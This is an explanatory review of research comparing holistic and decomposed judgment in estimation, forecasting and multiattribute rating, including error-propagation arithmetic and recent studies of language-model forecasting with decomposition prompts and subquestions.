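# Holistic and Decomposed Judgment: When Breaking a Question into Parts Helps

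## What does it mean to judge a question whole or in parts?

Holistic judgment means giving a single, direct answer to a whole question, whether the task is to estimate a quantity, rate an option or put a probability on an event. Decomposed judgment means answering parts of the question separately and using a stated rule to combine the answers into an overall figure. Decision analysts and forecasting researchers have compared the two since about 1970, though some studies call holistic judgment "global" or "wholistic" and decomposed judgment "disaggregated".

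*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) uses the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed new magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, yet they would probably reject any figure above 100 million or below 1,000. They therefore know something about the answer, though not much, since the upper bound is 100,000 times the lower one. The hope behind decomposition is that answering smaller questions, such as how many households keep exotic animals and how many of those would pay for a magazine, helps people use knowledge that they don't use when they answer the one big question.

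In his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made this idea central to decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. "The spirit of decision analysis is divide and conquer," he wrote (quoted in Cho, 1992, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*). The analyst breaks a complex problem into simple ones, thinks each through, and combines the results logically into a plan of action.

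The practice goes back at least to 1772, when Benjamin Franklin described it in a letter advising the chemist Joseph Priestley on a hard decision (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999). Franklin thought such decisions are hard because the reasons for and against never come to mind all at once. He suggested writing them in two columns over several days, striking out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides, and looking at what remained. Psychologists later gave a similar explanation based on limited working memory. Fischer (1972) drew on their experiments in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* to identify two weaknesses of holistic ratings. People attend to only a few of an option's attributes, and their random error grows as they try to consider more. Separate questions should ease both problems because each requires people to hold less in mind.

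Pitz, Heerboth and Sachs objected in a 1980 paper, which Cho discusses, that the smaller judgments come from the same person and may contain the same kinds of error. Whether decomposition helps therefore depends on how large the errors in the parts are and whether they shrink or grow when the parts are combined.

### Three combination rules

The combination rule is the arithmetic that turns the parts into an answer. Three such rules are common, and the examples below use invented figures.

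One way to combine the parts is to multiply them. To estimate the magazine's subscribers, a person might put the number of American households at 130 million, the share that raise exotic animals at 1 in 500, and the share of those that would subscribe at 1 in 20. Multiplying the three gives 13,000 subscribers. The last two figures are still guesses, but the first can be looked up in an almanac.

For ratings, the usual rule is a weighted sum. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence illustrates it with buying a car. The buyer divides 100 percent among the attributes that matter, divides ten points among the cars on each attribute, then multiplies each car's points by the weights and adds the results. Suppose price has a weight of 50 percent, safety 30 and styling 20, and a car gets 4, 3 and 6 points on them. Its score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.1. A rival with 4, 5 and 1 points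 scores 3.7. Decision analysts call such a score a multiattribute utility. A couple who disagree about which car to buy can use the method to see where they differ. If one of them would move ten percentage points of weight from styling to safety, the first car would score 3.8 and the rival 4.1.

Forecasters often estimate the probability of an event that requires several steps by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A,B). A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose A is the magazine's founders raising the money, B is a first issue appearing within a year, and C is the magazine still being in print three years later. If P(A) is 0.6, P(B|A) is 0.8 and P(C|A,B) is 0.5, the chance of all three is 0.24. For the second and third judgments, the person has to suppose that the earlier steps have succeeded, which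 is harder than it sounds and can introduce its own biases.

### Splitting is one act and combining is another

In decomposed judgment, someone splits a question into parts, and a person or spreadsheet combines the answers by rule. Either step can happen without the other. An admissions committee may split the question but use no rule, scoring grades, essay and references separately and then setting the scores aside to vote on a general impression. A clerk may also enter recorded test scores into a fixed formula when nobody has broken a judgment into parts. Researchers call this use of a formula mechanical combination.

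If a decomposed procedure beats a holistic one, people may have answered the small questions better than the large one, or the formula for combining their answers may have been more consistent than a person's overall impression of the same material. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) treats how far a question is split and how the answers are recombined as separate influences, each of which can change the estimate significantly.

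Each act can fail in its own way. Cho adopts Mosleh and Bier's distinction between parameter errors, which are mistakes in judging the parts, and modeling errors, which are mistakes in the structure, such as a missing part, the wrong formula, or a dependence between parts that the formula ignores. The magazine chain shows how much a modeling error can distort the result. A magazine cannot be in print unless it was launched, so the unconditional probability of C already includes the first two steps. A forecaster who multiplies the unconditional probabilities 0.6, 0.48 and 0.24 gets 0.07 instead of 0.24, even though each of the three is correct on its own.

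Weighted sums can fail in a similar way. Fischer points out that you can't find the value of a wardrobe by adding the number of left shoes to the number of right shoes. Counting pairs of shoes fixes that problem, and he thinks that with well-chosen attributes a sum suits most decisions whose consequences are certain. He is more doubtful when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of winning either $5,000 and a new Volvo or $10 and a rusty hubcap. A second offers an even chance of either $5,000 and the hubcap or $10 and the Volvo. Each item is equally likely in both gambles, so a person who values each outcome by adding the utilities of its two items must be indifferent between them. Most people whom Fischer asked informally preferred the second, which is sure to deliver something good. An additive rule can't represent that preference, however carefully the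 items are rated one by one.

### How errors reach the answer

Suppose now that the structure is right and only the parts are uncertain. With a product it is convenient to measure error in logarithms. The log error of an estimate is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value: 0 is perfect, 1 means ten times too high, −1 ten times too low. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log error of a product is the sum of the log errors of its parts. For three parts with log errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the variance of the result is

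Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + Var(e₃) + 2 [Cov(e₁,e₂) + Cov(e₁,e₃) + Cov(e₂,e₃)].

The covariances measure how far the errors move together. Each equals the correlation between two errors multiplied by both of their standard deviations.

For example, people's direct estimates on a question might have a log error with a standard deviation of 1.0, meaning they are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The question is then split into three parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, or a factor of about 2.5. Even with people's knowledge of each part held fixed, the benefit of splitting depends on how the errors correlate. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. The standard deviation is then 0.69, a factor of about 5, which is half the typical error factor of the direct estimate. If each pair of errors correlates at 0.5, each of the three covariances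 is 0.08. Doubled, they add another 0.48 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 0.98, a factor of 9.5, and almost eliminates the gain. With perfect correlation, the standard deviation is 1.2, a factor of 16, which is worse than the direct estimate.

When one person estimates all the parts, the errors may well lean the same way. Someone who overrates the appeal of exotic animals will probably overestimate both the number of owners and their interest in magazines. MacGregor and Armstrong give a simple example in which two parts are each 20 percent too high, which makes the product 44 percent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Their conditions for successful decomposition therefore include that people judge the parts with less relative error than the whole, and that the errors not have strong positive correlations. Negative correlations are better still, because the errors then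 offset each other. They concede that these conditions are hard to put into operational terms. An analyst rarely knows in advance how the errors will be correlated.

Errors in the parts do less harm when the parts are added than when they are multiplied. If a forecaster estimates sales in two regions and each figure is 20 percent too high, the total is also 20 percent too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* says that splitting can work for both sums and products, but that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

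A weighted average does better still, because the weights shrink each error before it enters the total. If three ratings on a 100-point scale have equal weights and independent errors of 10 points each, their average has an error of 10/√3, or 5.8 points. The error rises to 8.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10, the same as for a single rating, at perfect correlation. The benefit also depends on the weights. If one attribute has 80 percent of the weight and the other two have 10 percent each, independent errors give the average an error of 8.1 points. This fits Armstrong's 1985 argument, summarized by Cho, that splitting helps most when the parts are fairly independent, about equally important, and each backed by sound information.

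The average can still be less accurate than a holistic rating. A judge whose overall impressions have an error of only 5 points would be less accurate after switching to the three separate ratings. The calculations above also treat the weights as exact, but in practice people judge the weights too, and errors in those judgments affect the total. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) compares the random error of a weighted sum with that of a holistic rating and presents conditions under which the sum is more consistent.

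### How many parts to use

When parts are multiplied together, each additional part adds its own variance. Six independent parts with log errors of 0.4 each give a combined log error of 0.98, so doubling the number of parts in the earlier example raises the error as much as a correlation of 0.5 does. Splitting one of those parts in two helps only if both halves have independent errors below 0.28, which means people can judge each half to within a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.5 for the original part.

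In theory, splitting a question into more parts reduces the random error of a weighted average, though each added part helps less. If the weights are equal and each rating has an independent error of 10 points, the average has an error of 5.0 points with four ratings and 3.3 with nine. Cho found more generally that the variance of a weighted sum falls in most cases as the number of attributes rises, with each addition helping less. Ravinder (1992) did not detect this reduction in an experiment reported in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*. One group rated options described by three attributes and another rated options described by five, and there was no significant difference in the random error of their decomposed scores.

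A probability can also be calculated as a weighted average. To judge the chance that the magazine makes a profit, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a profit if the economy grows (say, 0.4) and if it does not (0.1), then weight the two estimates by the chances of growth (0.7) and no growth (0.3), which gives 0.31. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out the random error of such a figure from the errors of its components. They treated each component judgment as a true value plus a random error and allowed the errors to correlate. According to Cho, they concluded that decomposition can reduce error considerably, particularly when people can judge the components more precisely than the target, but that adding components reduces error only up to a point.

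That analysis held the quality of the component judgments fixed while their number grew. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) rejects this assumption as unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. The probabilities of the background events must sum to 1, so they get smaller as events are added, and the errors on them cannot stay the same size indefinitely. Once the model lets precision vary with the number of events, splitting may never be worthwhile, may always be worthwhile, or may help only near the best number of events. So the theory gives no single number that is best for every question. An analyst would need to find out empirically how quickly judgments deteriorate or improve as the questions get narrower.

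Practical advice on how finely to break a question down is correspondingly loose. Ward Edwards, a psychologist who developed a simple rating procedure of this kind, suggested in 1977 that eight attributes are plenty and fifteen too many. According to Cho, the usual rule is to keep dividing attributes until the lowest-level ones are easy to assess, which in effect leaves the decision to the analyst's intuition. A finer breakdown can make scores steadier, but it can also bias them toward whatever the analyst chose to break down, an effect that models of random error don't include. In a 1983 experiment by Weber that Cho describes, people rated cars either on cost per mile or on two components of it, depreciation and operating costs. Those who rated the components gave them significantly more combined weight than the others gave to the single attribute.

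Experiments compare the methods on accuracy, consistency on repetition, and agreement between methods. Some use more than one of these measures, and *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* uses the first two. Accuracy is closeness to a known answer. Studies of quantities often express it as an error ratio, the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, so that 1 is perfect. Consistency on repetition, or test-retest reliability, is how closely a person's answers to the same question match on two occasions, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Agreement between methods, or convergent validity, is how closely decomposed answers match holistic ones. Researchers rely on it for matters of preference, where there is no true answer to check, though two methods can agree while sharing a mistake.

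## Does splitting an estimate or a forecast make it more accurate?

The first experiments on splitting estimates clearly supported it. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, such as the number of packs of Polaroid color film that Americans used in 1970. In each class, a random half answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions about such things as the country's population, the share of families with cameras and the share of those with Polaroids, and simple arithmetic turned their answers into a total.

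The three groups of students gave 13 comparisons between the methods. Decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in nine and less accurate in only one, where their median error ratio was 6.0, against 5.9 for direct estimates. They also included fewer very large errors. On US tobacco production, 64 percent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20 percent of the decomposed ones. As the researchers had predicted, splitting helped most on the hardest questions. It made almost no difference on the number of American families, which students could already estimate to within about 40 percent.

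The size of the benefit varied widely, though. On the tobacco question, splitting reduced the median error from 103.2 to 2.1 in one group, from 18.0 to 7.4 in the second and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third. Essentially the same split therefore reduced the error 49-fold in one group and 1.6-fold in another, although wording and instructions varied a little between the groups.

In *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) asked people 16 questions of this kind, such as how many people US hospitals employ, and varied how much help they got. One group received a list of parts and instructions for combining them, another received only the parts, and another had to list its own. Accuracy again improved when people split the question. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, had earlier called the evidence meager. He thought the advice to decompose seemed reasonable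 but saw little evidence of when it was most useful.

### Large and unfamiliar quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong tried to fill that gap in 1994. They expected splitting to help with quantities that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little feel for such numbers and may guess something smaller that sounds more reasonable. They illustrate this lack of feel with a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The error went unnoticed in proofreading, and later papers repeated the figure without question.

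MacGregor and Armstrong first re-sorted the results of the two earlier studies. From the 1988 study they picked six quantities that had more than seven digits and on which people disagreed widely, such as the volume of mail that post offices handled. The median error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for decomposed ones. On five smaller quantities on which people agreed more closely, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates did slightly better, with a ratio of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed ones. On three extreme questions from the 1975 study, the ratios were 18.0 for direct estimates and 5.7 for decomposed ones. These results suggest their rule but are a weak test of it, because they chose the seven-digit cutoff after the fact, partly because it divided the questions about equally.

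The 99.3 is for pooled answers, not individual ones. In the 1988 data, each group's estimates were averaged (using the geometric mean, which averages logarithms) before being compared with the truth. Errors in opposite directions cancel in such an average, so a group can be wrong by a factor of 99 only if its members share a large bias. Splitting therefore reduced a shared bias, which the variance formula for random errors leaves out.

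In a new test, the two researchers recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten questions. They randomly assigned people to answer directly or in parts. The table shows the geometric mean of individual error ratios. The last column is the direct error divided by the decomposed error, so a figure above 1 means that splitting helped.

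| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct error | Decomposed error | Direct ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
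| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |

Splitting helped on five of the six extreme quantities, though only the gains on car accidents, area and wheat were statistically significant. The exception was *TV Guide*, where people judged the parts no more accurately than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong report that Hora, Dodd and Hora found the same pattern in 1993. In that study, splitting improved estimates of three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

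Direct estimates were more accurate for three of the four ordinary quantities. Decomposition did worst on Argentine immigration. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, which included the true figure of 2,800, while the middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. People were as uncertain about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts spread the answers out. This fits a remark in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?* (Baron, 1991) that decomposition helps when thinking is otherwise poor and may get in the way when it is adequate.

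### How large is the gain?

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result on the extreme questions as roughly a 20-fold improvement in accuracy, but their figure, 19.78, is the median difference between the error ratios. Differences are misleading here because a fall from 93 to 2 counts the same as a fall from 193 to 102, though the first nearly eliminates the error and the second only about halves it. Dividing the ratios question by question, as in the table, gives a median of 4.2 and a geometric mean of 4.7. The typical gain was about fourfold, but it varied very widely across questions.

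The same correction shrinks the reported harm on the ordinary questions. The paper reports a 458 percent increase in error, which is again a median difference. As a ratio, the typical decomposed error was about one and a half times the direct error.

Even the 50-fold gain on car accidents looks too high. The paper's quartiles show that a quarter of the decomposed estimates were below 1.2 million, which is at least 20 times too low. Another quarter were above 63 million, at least 2.6 times too high. Even if the other half of the estimates had been exactly right, the average error ratio would be at least 2.7, not 1.86. Correcting this error would not change the median gain of 4.2.

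The ordinary questions are also flawed, because two of the four, on immigrants and bank failures, made people guess the US population, which any analyst would look up. (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave their participants the figure in a 1993 study.) But errors in the population guesses explain little of why decomposition did worse on these two questions. The median population guess was wrong by a factor of 1.97 on the immigration question and 1.42 on bank failures. Removing those factors would reduce the decomposed errors to about 24 and 14, still above the direct errors of 4.89 and 10.45.

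Getting from the population to the answer was probably the greater problem. A person who starts with roughly 260 million Americans has to judge fractions that multiply to about 1 in 90,000 to reach 2,800 immigrants. Splitting the question this way meant working with extreme numbers to estimate one of ordinary size.

Splitting didn't help people get within 10 percent of the truth either. The experimenters asked people how likely their answers were to be that close. Direct estimators said 38.9 percent on average but came that close only 10.9 percent of the time, so they were overconfident by 28.0 points. People who worked in parts said 32.6 percent and came that close 9.0 percent of the time, a gap of 23.6 points. Their gap was smaller only because they gave lower probabilities.

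### Forecasts by people

The questions about wheat and car accidents have answers in almanacs, but forecasts concern events that haven't happened. People usually split forecasts into probabilities rather than magnitudes. A direct forecast for a plausible event also leaves less room for improvement. If the right probability is 50 percent, for example, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of two.

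The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looks for evidence that multiplying the probabilities of several steps improves forecasts, and finds very little. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who knew of only a few studies that had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's holistic ones. The successes they describe involved time series, such as monthly sales. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, people made better forecasts when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson later found that separate estimates also helped when several special events had disturbed a series at once. Forecasters in these tasks can study past values, but a one-off political event has no such record.

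Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) did test probabilities in a real forecasting setting, in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people for holistic forecasts of compound events, meaning combinations of simpler ones, and also calculated forecasts of compound events from the marginal and conditional probabilities the participants gave. The calculated forecasts were no better than the holistic ones at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. They were also no better calibrated, where good calibration means that events with a forecast of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

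Wright and his colleagues had also expected people to judge whole compound events less accurately than simple ones, but they found very little difference. That removes much of the reason for splitting, which assumes that the smaller judgments are easier. With 36 untrained forecasters, the study could have missed a modest gain, but it showed no improvement close to those on wheat or car accidents.

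A different kind of split worked better in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which a formula then combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when the questions were repeated. The formula took a weighted average instead of a product, which may explain part of the contrast with Wright's result. But the questions were factual, and the students could draw on what they already knew about the answers.

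The forum post proposes an experiment to find out whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate. Four people working in parallel, at 20 minutes a question, could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some decomposed and some not. But 70 forecasts would reveal only a large effect, because each question yields a single yes or no, and luck hides small differences in skill.

### Forecasts by language models

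Language models can answer hundreds of questions whose outcomes they haven't seen, so researchers can look for smaller effects. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. It tested four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 questions with outcomes in December 2024. A prompt for event decomposition worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and one for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a series of guessed quantities, worsened it by 0.008. Splitting by time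 improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the standard errors were only about 0.005, so the first two prompts are unlikely to have improved the score by more than a few thousandths.

A second study added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Only one of 18 prompts had a reliable effect, and it made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had written it. With this prompt, the model had to state its odds, think of two or three related statements that would change them, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then settle on a final figure.

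The instructions may be to blame, because they don't require estimates of how likely the related statements are or what the odds would be if the statements were false. Without those figures, no formula can combine the conditional odds correctly. The model has to combine them by rough judgment, after considering only cases in which the statements are true.

These results are a weak test of splitting, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing about a question has little knowledge to divide up. In the first study, the models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50 percent. The prompts supplied no news or research, and some questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature one week later.

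Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested splitting with stronger models and web research. They sampled 500 questions on subjects such as court cases, economic data and diplomacy, nearly all with outcomes by the end of 2025. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.141 without the subquestions and 0.132 with them. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4 percent of random resamplings of the data, which is suggestive but slightly short of the usual 95 percent standard.

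Gemini read the subforecasts alongside the original research and then made an overall judgment, without using a formula to combine them. The experiment therefore tested holistic forecasting with additional evidence more than decomposed judgment as defined here. The additional evidence could also explain the gain. The version with subquestions used more research, mostly from two days later, and two days of news can matter for questions about current events. A fair control would research the main question without splitting it, using the same effort on the same day.

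The improvement came from better calibration. Bosse and colleagues divide the Brier score into calibration error and the ability to tell events that happen from events that don't. With subquestions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but this ability declined slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. It should have improved if the subquestions had uncovered decisive facts. Across the full question set, the models tended to put too much probability on "yes", so the subquestions may mainly have made Gemini more realistic about how often events happen.

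### Choosing the parts

In most of the experiments with people, the researchers broke the question into parts, but someone with a new question has to do this alone. In 1975, Armstrong and his colleagues compared 11 students who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. The students who made their own split did worse on both problems, though not significantly. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, had more success training people, who learned to build complete and useful calculations for checking an estimate. But a wrong fact in the calculation could seriously bias the result.

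Language models may also have trouble choosing parts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a subquestion on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The researchers asked a small OpenAI model to name the cruxes of 59 games in a US college basketball tournament. The model then forecast each game nine times, and the researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual points on which they differed. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model named free-throw performance as a crux. One point on which its forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

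After grouping paraphrases, the researchers found that 13.4 percent of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. Shuffling the same cruxes at random between the lists, as if both came from a common pool, would have given 39.2 percent. On 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 percent. The lower actual figures mean that the two lists tended to contain different cruxes. Asking for more specific cruxes closed about a third of the gap between the actual and shuffled figures in the basketball games.

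Someone who decomposes a forecast has to choose the parts before working through the question. If those parts leave out the points on which the forecasts most depend, judging each part carefully won't resolve the main disagreement. The link to accuracy is indirect, however. A factor that every forecast treats the same way never counts as a crux, even if all of them get it wrong, and Reber and colleagues weighted trivial and decisive cruxes equally. On the Metaculus questions, the model that named the cruxes was also given only the question text, while the forecasts used web searches.

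CruxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Dai and colleagues described in Reber's paper, comes closer to measuring importance. It scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves once the crux's answer is known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the moment of resolution at random.

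## Do separate ratings beat one overall rating?

A forecaster can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but a person choosing between cars or job offers has no similar way to check a rating. Researchers have therefore compared holistic and decomposed ratings mostly through indirect tests, and the results don't all favor the same method.

Most of these studies decompose judgments using multiattribute utility, the weighted sum from the earlier car example. Fischer describes a version that sets the scales and weights more carefully than dividing up points does. Suppose a buyer who cares only about price and safety is choosing among cars that cost $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000, and the more expensive ones are safer. On each attribute, the best car gets 100 points, the worst gets 0, and the buyer rates the one in between. The cheapest car might get 100 for price and 0 for safety, the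 middle car 50 and 60, and the most expensive car 0 and 100.

To set the weights, the buyer compares the value of paying $20,000 instead of $30,000 with the value of moving from the least safe car to the safest. If the saving matters one and a half times as much, price gets a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4. The cheap car then scores 60, the middle car 54 and the expensive car 40. These weights apply only to these ranges. If prices ran from $24,000 to $26,000, price should get a much lower weight, even if the buyer considers money very important.

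Adding the points is valid when preferences on some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, a buyer who prefers the cheap car to the safe one when both have manual transmission should still prefer it when both are automatic. Fischer's example of left and right shoes doesn't meet this condition, because an extra left shoe is useful only with a matching right shoe.

### Agreement between the methods

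Some ratings can be checked against an outside criterion, such as an investor's ratings of stocks against the stocks' later returns. But in 1972 Fischer knew of only two experiments that had checked decomposed ratings this way, and both found them slightly better than holistic ones. Most researchers instead relied on convergent validity, the agreement between methods. In the studies Fischer reviews, the average correlation between a person's holistic and decomposed ratings usually fell between the low .80s and the high .90s, though one study found correlations in the low .60s.

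Fischer then ran his own experiment with six students at the University of Michigan, one of whom didn't finish. They judged 12 hypothetical cars described by three attributes (handling, fuel economy and rear-seat comfort) and 18 described by nine. They first judged each car as a whole in three ways: on a scale from 0 to 100, in dollars relative to a standard car, and through choices involving gambles. They then judged the attributes separately in the same three ways. The holistic and decomposed judgments generally agreed very closely for the three-attribute cars and somewhat less closely for the nine-attribute cars.

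We would expect a drop if people struggle to keep nine attributes in mind, but five students are too few to establish one. Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, found that a decision's complexity had no significant effect on agreement.

On the nine-attribute cars, Fischer's three decomposed methods also agreed with one another more closely than the three holistic methods did, with median correlations of .92 to .97 compared with .84 to .95. He took this as a sign that decomposition reduces random error. However, the decomposed methods had no such advantage on the three-attribute cars when he compared only how they ranked the cars. The students also made all their decomposed judgments last, after much practice with the same cars.

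In his second experiment, ten students rated 27 job offers that differed in salary, city and type of work, and they rated five of the offers twice, which provided a better benchmark. The two holistic ratings of the same offer differed by 6 points out of 100 on average. The median gap between decomposed and holistic ratings was 7 points, so the two methods agreed almost as closely as repeated holistic ratings did. Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, also reported very similar utilities from the two methods for jobs with three attributes.

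### Why agreement settles little

Agreement between the two methods can't show which is better. If they give the same scores, a decision maker might as well use the quicker one. If the scores differ, either method could be wrong.

Random error makes low agreement hard to interpret. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences rather than random error. Even if two methods measure the same preferences, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .7 and .9, that ceiling is √(0.7 × 0.9), or about .79. If the decomposed scores contained no error and the holistic ratings had a reliability of .4, the ceiling would be about .63. Fischer suspected that random error explained the results of the study with correlations in the low .60s.

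High agreement can also result from a study's design. Fischer points out that he gave his participants the list of attributes, as researchers do in nearly all such studies, so both methods drew on the same facts. Outside the laboratory, a person's overall impression may include things that are not on the list.

Weighted sums also change surprisingly little when the weights change. Fischer scored 1,000 randomly generated options with three sets of weights. The first gave the most important attribute 81 times the weight of the least important, the second gave it 9 times, and the third weighted all attributes equally. Scores from the 81-to-1 and 9-to-1 weights correlated at about .97. Scores from equal weights correlated at .86 to .89 with the 9-to-1 scores and at .74 to .77 with the 81-to-1 scores. A person could therefore misjudge the weights badly and still produce scores that agree well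 with a holistic rating.

However, this robustness depends on the options being compared. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, accept that weights hardly matter when attributes are uncorrelated or positively correlated. But a sensible buyer ignores any car that another car matches or beats on every attribute. Among the remaining cars, one that is better on one attribute is usually worse on another, so the weights matter a great deal.

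The three cars above show the effect. If the buyer swaps the weights, giving safety 0.6 and price 0.4, the scores change from 60, 54 and 40 to 40, 56 and 60. The order reverses, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −.85. Adding two terrible cars, one rated 10 on both attributes and the other 5 on both, raises the correlation to +.84, though nobody would buy either one and the choice among the original three is as sensitive to the weights as before. Fischer's job experiment had a similar weakness. He used every combination of salary, city and work, so one offer was the best on all three and most of the others were easy to reject.

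*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* reports a 1982 experiment that tested how well five weighting methods predicted people's choices. Seventy people evaluated hypothetical college applicants on two test scores, high-school grades and extracurricular activity, and each also chose between applicants in 20 pairs. Equal weights predicted these choices clearly worse than the other methods, which did about equally well on average. One of the successful methods used regression to infer the weights from a person's holistic ratings. A formula could therefore extract enough information from holistic ratings to predict the choices about as well as directly stated weights did.

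### Consistency and choices

Repeating a rating measures random error more directly than comparing two methods does. In Ravinder's experiment with three and five attributes, people repeated both kinds of rating, and in both groups the decomposed scores had significantly less random error than the holistic ones. This is the best evidence here that averaging several judgments cancels some of their errors.

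Steadier scores don't guarantee a steadier ranking. Cho asked people to evaluate six job offers in two sessions, two weeks apart, giving either one overall rating or separate ratings for up to twelve attributes. With more attributes, scores changed significantly less between sessions, but the correlation between sessions did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that averages tend to bunch together. If every score moved halfway toward 50, the changes between sessions would also halve, but the ranking would be no more stable. Cho concluded that decomposition may not make the order of preference more consistent, and choices often depend on that order.

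Results also vary with the measure in research on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare attributes and options two at a time and a calculation turns the comparisons into scores. Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, found that decomposed judgments were more consistent than holistic ones. But in their 1998 study of the same technique, a measure of how stable the rankings were over time went against the principle that dividing a judgment into parts improves it. Morera (1997), in *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making*, compared the methods on agreement, stability over time and external validity (agreement with an objective criterion). He concluded that the case for dividing a decision depends on which criterion the researcher chooses.

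Researchers can also compare the two methods by how closely raters agree with one another. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared the methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006). People at scientific conventions gave presentations either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters who gave separate ratings agreed more closely with one another, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, with posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Closer agreement makes a decision depend less on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the panel picks better science.

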